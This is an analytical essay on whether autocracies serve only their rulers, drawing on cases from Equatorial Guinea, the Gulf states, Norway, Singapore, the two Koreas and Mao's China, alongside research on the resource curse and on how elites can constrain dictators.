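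In Equatorial Guinea, about 180 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990, and a little over 70 do now. That is a large improvement during Obiang's rule. But the rate in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole also fell from about 180 to about 70 over the same period, even though oil had made Equatorial Guinea's GDP per person one of the highest in Africa and far above the regional average.

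Equatorial Guinea's government spent heavily, but mostly on construction. According to Human Rights Watch, it spent about $230 million on health and education together in 2011, at a time when it was spending around $4 billion a year on roads, public buildings and other projects. Construction offers officials more chances to profit than nurses' salaries do, and Human Rights Watch found that officials had stakes in companies that won the contracts.

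Court cases against Obiang's son Teodorín, now the vice president, provide unusually detailed evidence of what one member of the inner circle received. The US Justice Department alleged that he had amassed more than $300 million in assets on an official salary of less than $100,000 a year. In 2014 he settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to give up a $30 million mansion in Malibu, a Ferrari and part of his collection of Michael Jackson memorabilia. A Paris court convicted him in 2017 of laundering embezzled public money. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2021, along with a three-year suspended prison sentence, a €30 million fine and the confiscation of a mansion on the Avenue Foch. Equatorial Guinea claimed the mansion was its embassy, but the International Court of Justice rejected this in 2020.

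If the American allegation is right, Teodorín's assets were worth more than Equatorial Guinea spent on health and education in a year. The US government later used $26.6 million from the settlement to pay for vaccines and medical programmes there.

This is close to what the strong form of the claim predicts. The weak form explains it too, because Obiang needed very few people. Foreign companies pump the oil from platforms at sea, where strikers and protesters can't easily reach it. Members of his clan hold the top military posts, and for years Moroccan soldiers guarded him. His uncle's regime had also killed or driven out much of the educated population, so few groups could bargain with Obiang when the oil arrived.

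### Deposits in tax havens

Bank deposits are harder for investigators to find than mansions and sports cars. In 2004 a US Senate inquiry found that Riggs Bank in Washington had managed accounts worth up to $700 million for Equatorial Guinea's government, its officials and their families. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (2017), Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues looked for similar deposits abroad across all oil-producing autocracies. They used restricted data from the Bank for International Settlements, which show how much residents of each country held in banks in 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, in every quarter from 1977 to 2010.

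A ruler can decide how much oil to produce, perhaps because he wants money to hide, but most rulers have no control over the world price. The study therefore looked at what happened when the price changed, and compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones that had a similar kind of government. When the price doubled, deposits from oil-rich autocracies rose by 22%, or almost 1.5% of GDP. Since a doubling also raised these countries' GDP by about 10%, the share of the windfall that went into havens was

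1.5 / 10 = 15%.

Deposits from oil-rich countries that were not autocracies did not respond, and price rises for commodities that governments don't usually control had no similar effect.

The data show each depositor's country but not their identity, so some of the money may have belonged to businesses. Andersen and colleagues have good reason to suspect politicians, because deposits from autocracies start to rise a few quarters before an election, when a ruler might worry about losing power. The rise is larger in autocracies with a lot of oil. The 15% is also an incomplete measure of what elites take, since it leaves out houses, cars and anything spent at home. The main estimate also excludes money held through shell companies in places like the British Virgin Islands. The other 85% could have gone to clinics, the military or the president's relatives.

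### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are autocracies with more oil and gas per citizen than Equatorial Guinea had, but their citizens live well. They pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care, cheap electricity, help with housing and, in most cases, a well-paid government job if they want one. In early 2011 Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free basic food for over a year.

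Gulf citizens have little say over how the oil wealth is shared. Qatar held its first national election for part of its advisory council in 2021 and abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024. In the Emirates, the rulers choose who may vote for half of a council that can only advise. Kuwait long had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, which puts at risk the jobs and services that depend on being a citizen. Kuwaitis could not vote on this, and their benefits are worth less because the emir can cancel them.

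Most residents were never entitled to these benefits. Citizens make up about 30% of Kuwait's 5 million people and about 10% to 12% of the population in Qatar and the Emirates. The rest are mainly migrants, many of them from South Asia, who build the roads, clean the houses and can be sent home. Traditionally, an employer sponsored each worker and could stop him from changing jobs. Qatar removed that power in 2020 and introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing. Many migrants still earn several times what they could at home, which is why they come. They are better off than before, but their share of the oil wealth is about as unfair as any group's could be.

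The arithmetic explains much of the gap. Qatar expected about $42 billion from oil and gas in its 2025 budget, which is $120,000 for each of its roughly 350,000 citizens but less than $14,000 if divided among all 3.1 million residents. Equal rights for migrants might therefore cut a citizen's share by nearly nine tenths. This gives citizens a reason to support the system, even if they would like more control over the ruler.

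This still doesn't explain why Gulf rulers share so much with citizens when Obiang shared so little. If a small group can run the oil industry and the police, Qatar's emir could presumably have kept more for himself. Scholars have suggested several reasons:

- Gulf rulers had to bargain before they had oil. The ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar once depended on merchants for money. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made these governments less accountable to the merchants, but by then the merchants were organised and it was cheaper to pay them than to fight them.
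- Small states with rich neighbours need loyal citizens. Iraq occupied Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991, and its government had little success in finding Kuwaitis who would serve it.
- The ruling families are large, with relatives in many ministries, so a ruler who kept everything would make enemies of people well placed to remove him.
- Migrants do most of the work and can be deported if they protest. Research that Ross reviews suggests that immigration may help oil-rich governments block democratic movements.

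Some rulers may also have felt a duty to their people. That motive is hard to separate from fear, but the timing of the largest payments suggests fear. In September 2011, during the Arab uprisings, Qatar raised basic pay by 60% for citizens in civilian government jobs and by 120% for military officers. Kuwait's grant came days after Ben Ali fled Tunisia, although the government said the grant was to celebrate 50 years of independence.

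Gulf citizens do well under rulers who don't need their work or their taxes, which is a clear exception to the strong form of the claim. The weak form holds only because it also counts a ruler's need to avoid revolt, which is much harder to measure than tax revenue. The treatment of migrants fits the claim better, since the rulers need their labour but can replace any one of them.

### Norway

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913. Phillips Petroleum found the first large Norwegian oil field in 1969, so the politicians who decided what to do with the money already had to answer to voters, courts and newspapers. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns large stakes in the fields. It puts its net oil revenue into a fund that parliament created in 1990. At the end of 2025, the fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner ($2 trillion),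 or more than $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

The central bank manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry, invests only abroad and publishes what it owns. Only parliament can approve withdrawals, and since 2001 it has followed a guideline that over time the government should spend only the fund's expected real return. The guideline now puts this at 3% a year:

average yearly transfer to the budget = 0.03 × value of the fund.

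If an oil boom brings in an extra 100 billion kroner, Norway's government can spend about 3 billion more each year instead of 100 billion at once. This leaves a party that wants to buy votes before an election with very little extra money to do so. The 3% limit is not in the constitution, so a majority in parliament could drop it. Governments have also spent more than 3% in bad years, as the guideline allows.

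An autocrat can set up a fund like Norway's, but he can't easily give anyone the power to stop him from emptying it. Kuwait started investing oil money abroad in 1953, long before Norway had any, and Equatorial Guinea has a fund for future generations too. Kuwaiti law restricts what officials may disclose about Kuwait's fund, while any Norwegian can look up the Norwegian fund's shareholdings online.

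Norway also depended less on oil than the Gulf states. Ross calculated that fuel exports came to 13% of its GDP in 1995, against 46% in Kuwait and 34% in Qatar. The Norwegian government kept taxing wages and spending heavily, so it still depended on its people's work. We can't tell from one country whether democracy, a varied economy or good policy protected it, but research across many countries points to democracy. Caselli and Tesei find that natural resource windfalls have no effect on the political system of democracies, but make moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic. Deeply entrenched autocracies hardly change, perhaps because they have little democracy left to remove.

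A country that votes before its oil windfall can still lose its democracy. Venezuela was a democracy for decades, arguably funded by oil, but it became an autocracy after 1998 while it continued to depend on oil revenue.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

The resource curse is the disputed claim that wealth from oil or minerals tends to make a country's government worse or its development slower. Most research on its politics is about whether oil prevents democracy, which is a separate question from whether people benefit. As Ross points out, countries with as much oil as Saudi Arabia are surely far richer than they would be without it. But oil could still harm people by keeping a bad ruler in office longer.

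Ross's study of 2001 covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and scored each from 0 (least democratic) to 10. Leaving out some of the controls, his main equation was

score = −0.035 × oil + 0.92 × ln(income per person) + 0.25 × score five years earlier + other factors,

where "oil" is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, at 46%, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar country without oil. The pattern was not limited to the Middle East.

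The equation holds income constant, but oil also raises income, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. On these figures, an oil boom would have to multiply income five to six times to cancel the 1.6 points. Equatorial Guinea's boom raised income by more than that, and Obiang still wins elections with about 95% of the vote.

A more serious problem, reported in a footnote to the paper, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself over time. Oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for older reasons, such as colonial history, that the equation didn't account for.

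Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries through time using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied with the same data. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data show almost nothing about oil's effects. For much of the remaining period, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments seized control in the 1970s, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil helps rulers by giving them money, it should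 have started to do so at about that time.

Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross also point out that a country can become somewhat more democratic in spite of its oil. Oil producers did so after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further towards democracy, so oil's effect can be seen only by comparing the two groups.

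This is a strong reply on method, but the estimated effect changes a lot with the year chosen for the break. With a break in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points with a break in 1984. Nationalisation took years and happened at different times in different countries, so no single date is obviously right, and researchers could choose one that gives a larger effect.

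Smith and Waldner raise a different objection in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021). They argue that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it reflects which states survived. Suppose ten small sheikhdoms are all autocracies, and five have oil. Foreign powers protect those five for their oil, while larger neighbours absorb the others. A researcher who later lists the world's countries will find five small autocracies with oil and none without, and may conclude that oil made them autocratic, when it only allowed them to survive. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) sets out this argument formally. When Smith and Waldner correct for the missing states, they no longer find a curse. They also point to Mexico and Indonesia, which both produced a great deal of oil and became democracies around the end of the last century.

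Other results are mixed. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy. But Ross's review cites a statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found a negative effect that was robust and not trivial. These studies probably all omit the sheikhdoms that disappeared, and pooling them doesn't remove that shared bias. The evidence supports the claim that oil has helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, most clearly in the Gulf, but it doesn't support a general law.

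If oil protects autocrats, they should weaken when it runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. This count proves little by itself, because many countries without oil also became more democratic in the same decades. But compared with the trend among other oil producers, democracy scores rose by about 9 percentage points in 15 years. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. Among the largest producers that peaked after 1980, of which there were only six, the rise was about 20 points.

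These are averages, and a ruler can stay in power after his country's oil production declines. Equatorial Guinea's production has fallen by more than four fifths since 2005, but Obiang is still president, with Teodorín as his deputy.

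## Singapore and the two Koreas

Singapore and South Korea had no oil to sell, yet both grew much richer under autocrats. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959, when it was a self-governing British colony, until 1990. General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961 and ruled until his intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979. Both cases count against the strong claim that dictatorship benefits only the ruler's inner circle, because millions of people outside those circles became healthier, better educated and much less poor. North Korea started with the same people and much the same history as the South, but under the Kim family it fell far behind and suffered a famine.

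### Lee Kuan Yew

Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, calculate that Singapore's income per person grew by 5.8% a year from independence in 1965 to 1990, enough to more than quadruple it. Life expectancy rose from about 66 in 1960 to 75 in 1990. About half of adults could read in 1957, and about 90% could by 1990. The share of the population living in public housing rose from 9% in 1960 to nearly 90% in 1990, when most of these residents owned their flats on long leases.

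A law let Singapore's government buy land for less than the market price. The government also made workers and employers pay into a savings fund, which people could use to buy government-built flats. Tax breaks attracted foreign manufacturers, and schools taught English and the technical skills those firms wanted. Lee Kuan Yew paid officials well and let investigators pursue his ministers. In 1986 the minister responsible for housing killed himself while under investigation for bribery.

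Lee's opponents and the trade unions suffered much of the harm. In February 1963 the authorities arrested more than 100 opposition politicians, unionists and activists in a single operation. Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, spent 22 years in detention without trial. Lee's party won every seat in all four general elections from 1968 to 1980. Laws passed in 1968 cut holidays and stopped unions from bargaining over hiring, dismissals and promotions. Singapore had 116 strikes in 1961 and none between 1978 and 1985.

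Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of South Korea* (2017) points out that Singapore and Hong Kong were already trading ports in colonial times, so Lee did not take over a poor fishing village. Hong Kong also grew about as fast as Singapore under British officials who interfered less with business, which makes it harder to credit Lee personally. But Hong Kong's people could not vote their rulers out either, so the comparison is not evidence that a democracy would have done as well.

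Nobody has shown that Lee looted the state, but his family kept a great deal of power. His son was prime minister from 2004 to 2024, and his son's wife ran Temasek, a state investment company, for most of that time.

### Park Chung-hee

South Korea was far poorer than Singapore in 1961. By 1979 its average income had more than tripled. Life expectancy rose from about 55 to about 66, and the share of teenagers in secondary school rose from under 30% to over 70%. Housing fell behind because families were moving to the cities faster than anyone built homes. There were about 78 homes for every 100 households in 1970 and about 71 in 1980.

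Some of the groundwork predated Park's rule. Most children already attended primary school by 1960. Land reform under Syngman Rhee, an earlier autocrat, had also turned most tenant farmers into owners around 1950. For example, a tenant who grew 100 sacks of rice a year and owed his landlord half would keep 50. Under the reform, he would pay the government 30 sacks a year for five years and then own the land. He would keep 70 sacks a year at first, and 100 before tax from the sixth year. Rhee had a selfish reason to do this, since the communists had already given land to farmers in the North. The reform also left few big landlords who could obstruct Park's plans for industry.

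Park took control of the banks and used them to make firms export. A firm that borrowed $1 million at 6% when other borrowers paid 25% saved $190,000 a year, but it could lose the cheap loan if it missed its export target. Manufacturers couldn't easily fake sales to American department stores, so the loans rewarded firms for becoming more productive. Ben Ali's relatives, by contrast, profited from rules that kept competitors out of the Tunisian market. Park's party took money from the firms it favoured, but South Korea's exports still rose from about $40 million in 1961 to about $15 billion in 1979.

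Scholars call a government like Park's or Lee's a developmental state, meaning one in which capable officials work closely with private firms to industrialise the country.

Park narrowly beat Kim Dae-jung in the 1971 presidential election, then abolished direct presidential elections the next year. His agents kidnapped Kim from a Tokyo hotel in 1973. The government made it a crime to criticise the new constitution, and in 1975 it hanged eight men less than a day after the supreme court upheld their death sentences. A court cleared them in 2007. The government also kept unions weak, and in 1970 a young garment worker, Jeon Tae-il, burned himself to death in protest at working conditions. Factory wages more than doubled after inflation under Park, so Besley and Kudamatsu go too far when they write that workers gained little from growth because the regime held down wages. But workers had little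 power to demand a larger share or shorter hours.

### The Kim family

In 1945 the Soviet Union and the United States divided Korea between them. Most of the heavy industry was in the North, where Kim Il-sung ruled from 1948 until his death in 1994. His son Kim Jong-il succeeded him, and his grandson Kim Jong-un has ruled since 2011. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) describes a winning coalition of family members, party leaders and military officers. According to the paper, the North's economy kept pace with the South's for decades but began a long decline in the late 1970s. Reforms failed because the people in charge of them also ran the planned economy and protected its main beneficiaries.

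No one outside the North Korean government has reliable figures for the country's income. Besley and Kudamatsu use a standard international dataset in which North Korean income per person grew by 3.75% a year from 1970 to 2003. It would then have more than tripled over a period that included a famine, which is hard to believe. In the same data, income grew slightly faster under Kim Il-sung than under Lee Kuan Yew. The Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, now puts average income in the North at about a thirtieth of the South's. Its estimate relies on South Korean prices, and other methods give different ratios, but the gap is enormous by any method.

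Height and life expectancy are better evidence. In studies of refugees, North Korean men are typically 3 to 8 cm shorter than South Korean men. Most refugees come from poor provinces near the Chinese border, so the gap for the whole population may be smaller. The United Nations estimates that North Koreans live about ten years less than South Koreans.

North Korea's famine of the mid-1990s followed the loss of cheap Soviet fuel and then severe floods. Estimates of the death toll run from about 240,000 to more than 3 million, in a population of about 22 million. The highest estimates come from interviews with refugees, whose home provinces were among the worst hit, while the lowest rely on the country's own censuses. Many researchers favour 600,000 to 1 million. Bad weather doesn't explain why so many people died, since a government can import food. North Korea's rulers cut their purchases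 of food abroad when aid arrived, and in 1999 they bought about 40 old fighter jets from Kazakhstan.

South Korea was also an autocracy for most of the period before 1987, so comparing the two Koreas does not compare autocracy with democracy. The South's average income has roughly quadrupled since then, so more than half of today's absolute income gap with the North opened after the South became democratic. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the Kims, because the North had a planned economy and traded mostly with the Soviet bloc, while the South had private firms and could sell to Americans.

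### Whether the rulers were better men

An honest ruler was evidently not essential to growth. After Park, South Korea grew 6.6% a year, by Besley and Kudamatsu's figures, under General Chun Doo-hwan, whom the supreme court later ordered to repay about $250 million in bribes. Lee and Park may still have done better than the Kims because they cared more about their people. Lee's record fits this fairly well, since he could probably have taken much more for himself.

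Wanting the country to develop was not enough either. Hanson and Gallagher argue that leaders in both Koreas, China, Taiwan and Vietnam were all strongly committed to industrialisation. If that is right, the countries fared differently because of the policies their leaders chose and whether anyone could make them change those policies when they failed.

### Threats from abroad and nothing to sell

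Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005), in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*, argue that rulers in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore built capable governments because they had no easier way to survive. The paper calls their situation systemic vulnerability, meaning that the rulers feared attack from abroad, faced a population that might revolt unless it received something, and had no major export commodity to pay for an army or keep the public content.

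Together, these pressures leave a ruler with few options. Suppose he needs $60 million a year for the army and another $60 million to keep farmers and workers quiet, but collects only $70 million in taxes. If he has an oil field that brings in $50 million, he can pay for both and leave the economy alone. Without the oil, he has to make people more productive so that the same tax rates bring in more. He needs schools to do that, and officials who can tell which factories are promising.

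Doner and colleagues trace this process through three stages. Governments first invested in farming and education and protected new industries. They then promoted simple exports made by low-paid workers. When wages rose, they resisted pushing them back down and helped firms make more advanced products. Singapore raised wages from 1979 so that firms would stop relying on cheap labour. Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines never faced all three pressures at once, and Doner and colleagues think this is why their governments remained less capable.

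Singapore's situation in the 1960s fits the argument well. It had separated from Malaysia, Indonesia had recently attacked it, and Britain was about to close military bases that made up about a fifth of the economy. Lee needed conscripts, taxpayers and workers whom foreign firms would hire. Doner and colleagues therefore offer strong support for the weak form of the claim.

The obvious objection is North Korea, whose rulers also faced a powerful enemy and had no oil to export, yet let people starve. Soviet and Chinese aid may have relieved the pressure on them, but the South also received a great deal of American aid. Vulnerable governments can also fail before anyone counts them as developmental states, as South Vietnam did in 1975 after facing invasion and rural unrest. Systemic vulnerability can give a ruler a reason to develop the country, but it doesn't ensure that he knows how to, or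 that he won't find repression easier.

### American aid and pressure

American aid paid for most of South Korea's imports in the 1950s, but the economy grew slowly. Exports took off after the aid began to shrink, as one would expect if Park needed another source of dollars. The United States still helped by keeping troops in the country, buying Korean goods and paying for South Korea's part in the Vietnam War. It also pressed Park to restore elections in 1963. According to a former intelligence chief cited by Besley and Kudamatsu, Park feared only Kim Dae-jung and the US Congress.

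American support alone can't explain the outcome, since Mobutu had plenty of it too. One difference is that the United States could tolerate corruption in Zaire, while a weak South Korea might have fallen to the North. Park also had firms and officials capable of using the money, whereas Mobutu had given many of Zaire's businesses to people who could not run them.

### An elite that can remove its leader

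Besley and Kudamatsu offer an explanation that works even if the ruler is selfish and faces no foreign threat. In their model, a country has two groups, and the ruler belongs to the one in power. He divides public money between the groups and always favours his own. He also decides on a policy that could benefit everyone, such as hiring a competent builder for a dam. Only the ruler knows which builder is competent, and an incompetent one offers him a bribe.

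Some rulers are honest and always choose well. The others will take the bribe if it is worth their while. After seeing the result, insiders from the ruling group decide whether to replace the ruler. Besley and Kudamatsu call these insiders the selectorate, a narrower use of the word than in selectorate theory. If they remove him, the other group gets a chance to take power. The insiders therefore dismiss a bad ruler only if

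chance of losing power × cost of losing it < chance that a successor is honest × value of the right policy.

Suppose the right policy is worth $1,000 to each insider and one in five possible successors is honest. Replacing a bad ruler then gives each insider an expected gain of $200. If the other group took over, each insider would lose $2,000 in favours.

| Chance that the other group takes over | Expected gain from replacing the ruler | Expected loss | What the insiders do |
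|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $100 | Replace him |
| 50% | $200 | $1,000 | Keep him |

In the model's first case, a dishonest ruler knows he will lose his job if he builds a bad dam. If bribes average $10 million, he will turn down $8 million today, but only so that he can stay in office and take a later bribe. He would still accept $15 million. In the second case he takes every bribe, because the insiders fear the other group more than they fear him.

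A ruler might also pay the insiders to keep him. In the first case, each insider gains only $100 by replacing him, so he could buy off 1,000 of them for $100,000. A $10 million bribe would easily cover that, but buying off a million insiders would cost $100 million. Good government therefore requires insiders who are secure in power and too numerous or too well protected for the ruler to bribe or intimidate.

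Gilli and Li (2021) add that a bad ruler has a reason to imitate a good one only while insiders are unsure which he is. In their model, a dictator can therefore make worse choices when insiders are better informed.

Besley and Kudamatsu tested the theory on autocracies since about 1950. The successful ones had a 13% chance of changing leaders in any year, compared with 7% for the others. The link held for economic growth but not for health or schooling, and it may not be causal. They also looked at what happened when a leader died or fell ill. After the dictator of Guinea died in 1984, soldiers overthrew his party within about a week, so its leaders had probably been right to fear losing power without him. In Portugal, which had been doing much better than Guinea, the army kept control after António Salazar's stroke in 1968.

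Romania, Spain and South Korea scored highest on growth, health and schooling together, but only Romania fits the theory well. Senior communists there openly challenged one leader in 1956 and chose the next in 1965. Besley and Kudamatsu find nobody who could credibly have removed Franco in Spain or Park in South Korea, where Park repeatedly purged the heads of his intelligence agency. They suggest that Park's supporters ended competitive elections because opposition voters would never reward him for growth. A simpler explanation is that Park had nearly lost one. Income per person grew by 6.6% a year between 1963 and 1972, when he still had to face voters, so elections had not prevented rapid growth.

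Lee fits only in part. His party has kept power under three later prime ministers, so its leaders had little reason to fear losing power without him. But he led the government for 31 years and stayed in the cabinet until 2011, and nobody can tell whether the party would have removed him if the economy had failed.

North Korea fits the model less well than it first appears to. The model can explain why officials would tolerate a disastrous ruler, since they might lose everything if the South took over. But the ruling group kept power after Kim Il-sung died in 1994 and again after Kim Jong-il died in 2011. Under the model, that would ordinarily suggest the group was secure enough to dismiss a failing leader. Perhaps it was secure only as long as power passed to another Kim.

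### Whether coalition size explains the difference

Selectorate theory predicts that rulers with small winning coalitions will favour private rewards over public goods. Hanson and Gallagher compared North and South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, and China before and after its reforms. They judged that all these governments had small coalitions, although some presided over rapid growth and others over poverty. In their view, the interests of a coalition's members mattered more than its size. North Korea's coalition consisted of people who depended on the state, while South Korea's included businessmen who wanted to export and officials who supported them.

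Rulers in several of these countries also provided schools and health care while suppressing dissent. A later version of selectorate theory counts political freedoms among public goods, so it assumes that rulers can't provide such services without also allowing dissent. Singapore, which was not among Hanson and Gallagher's cases, shows that a government can build flats while jailing its critics.

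Hanson and Gallagher's comparison is evidence against a simple link between coalition size and growth, but it isn't a statistical test. They did not measure the coalitions, and adding businessmen to a group of generals could make it larger as well as more varied. The businessmen's influence may also have resulted from growth. Park's junta arrested many of South Korea's leading businessmen in 1961, and they became powerful partly because he later lent them so much money.

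### Choosing an autocrat

Tens of millions of people gained under Lee and Park, and the gains went well beyond roads in a favoured district. This refutes the strong claim that dictatorship benefits only the ruler and a favoured few. Their rule is consistent with the weaker claim that dictators benefit the people they need, because both men needed skilled workers and loyal soldiers for as long as they were in power. We therefore can't tell how either would have treated people he didn't need.

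Singapore and South Korea both easily pass the before-and-after test, but it is less clear that their governments did better than others would have. South Korea had an elected government for nine months before Park's coup. That government was already drawing up a five-year economic plan, which Park's junta later adapted. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, a democracy whose voters reward good policy usually does better than even a well-run autocracy, and an autocracy whose insiders can't remove a bad ruler does worst.

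Successes like these are also rare, and people can't reliably recognise them in advance. Koreans who wanted a strong leader in 1948 could have ended up with Rhee or with Kim Il-sung, and for about two decades Kim looked like the better choice. After visiting North Korea in 1964, the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson wrote about a "Korean miracle" there.

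## China from Mao's famine to Xi Jinping

The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, but the division of power among its leaders has changed twice. Mao Zedong dominated the party until he died in 1976. From about 1978 its senior leaders shared power to some extent, and since 2012 Xi Jinping has taken most of it. Because the party stayed in charge throughout, comparing these periods gives a rough test of how much it matters whether one man can decide alone.

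### How the Great Leap Forward led to famine

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged farms into huge communes. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming, many of them to make iron and steel. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked colleagues who wanted to go more slowly and promoted those who supported him.

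Local officials then competed to report enormous harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed to have grown about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare. By September a claim from Qinghai had reached 64 tonnes, several times what the best farms manage today. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data exaggerated their grain output that year. Shandong reported about four times its real harvest, while Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13%.

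These reports made China's leaders worry about having too much grain, so they cut the area sown with it by about 10% in 1959. They also exported a record 4.16 million tonnes more grain than they imported, enough to feed about 22 million people for a year.

The government took about 21% of the harvest from the villages in 1958 and about 28% in 1959, while the harvest fell by 15%. For every 100 tonnes they grew in 1958, the villages kept 79. A year later they grew 85 and kept 61. Peasants couldn't make up the difference because the government had banned private grain stores and markets and stopped people from moving away.

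In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign and the false reports. Mao purged him, and frightened officials went on reporting good harvests while people around them starved. The central government did not send large amounts of grain to the countryside until 1961.

### Why more people died where more grain grew

The villages as a whole still had enough to eat. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimate that the 1959 harvest left rural people about 2,329 calories each per day after procurement, and that they needed 804 to survive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy children. The survival figure looks too low, but the average also exceeded the higher figure. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others. During the famine, death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person,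 a pattern that Meng and colleagues did not find in other years.

Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's deliveries in advance, using harvest figures that were often two years old. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. In one year out of five, the harvest is 20% smaller. The government sets deliveries so that all three get the same amount of food on average.

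| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year there are still 336 tonnes, or 112 for each place. Region A goes hungry even though it grew the most, because its harvest fell by 50 tonnes but it still delivered the same amount.

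Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. They calculated harvests from weather, land and population because officials had falsified the harvest figures. They also checked the pattern against the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the procurement system was inherently rigid. When floods ruined harvests in 1954, the government took less grain from Hubei province and sent grain there. Procurement followed the size of the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They conclude that the government could adjust when it knew a harvest had failed, but didn't know about the failures in those two years.

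Provincial leaders may have made the famine worse by taking extra grain to win promotion. Both papers cite a 2011 article by James Kung and Shuo Chen for this claim, but the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that possible errors make the article's core findings unreliable. Kung tested the idea again in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership of the party's Central Committee. He again concluded that career incentives increased grain procurement.

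### How many people died

Estimates run from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths. Researchers usually calculate the toll for each year as

excess deaths = (death rate that year − normal death rate) × population.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on what death rate researchers treat as normal. China had about 650 million people, so assuming a normal rate of 11 per thousand instead of 15 adds 2.6 million deaths a year to the estimate. Researchers also have to guess how many deaths nobody recorded.

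The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated that the famine killed 36 million people and, according to Jonathan Mirsky's review of his book, prevented 40 million births. The historian Frank Dikötter puts the death toll at 45 million, about 10 million higher than most experts' estimates, according to a review in the London Review of Books. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes how officials also beat people to death for trying to flee or on suspicion of hoarding grain.

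### The dictator's information problem

Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argues that a dictator can't tell whether people really support him, because they have good reason to pretend. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen.

People who fear a ruler will also hide failures from him. Suppose the harvest fails in 40 of 100 counties, and nine out of ten officials there lie about it because admitting it could end their careers. The ruler hears of only four failures, which he might blame on local bad luck. He could correct for this by multiplying by ten, but only if he knew what share of officials were lying. Punishing those who report bad news leads more of them to lie.

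Mao did allow for some exaggeration. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture told him that the harvest was about 425 million tonnes after correcting for inflated reports, and 375 million at worst. The real figure was about 200 million. The government had also closed off other ways of learning the truth. It had shut private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the newspapers printed only successes.

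According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned only in October 1960 about the famine in Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people had died. He later asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

Scholars disagree about how much Mao knew. Fan and colleagues found that provincial officials were already returning more grain to the hungriest areas in 1959, while the central government did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. They infer that the provinces knew about the famine and Beijing didn't. But their data would look the same if Beijing knew and cared more about cities and exports. The leaders did receive a few reports of shortages in 1959, and told local officials to find their own solutions. Dikötter, who worked in the party's archives, thinks the leaders were well informed. Even if Mao didn't know, that is a poor excuse, because he had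 made it dangerous to tell him the truth.

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) points out that repression can help a ruler, because it can also leave his opponents unsure how popular he is. But it then leaves him with a bad choice between sending out the police when there may be no threat and holding them back when there may be one.

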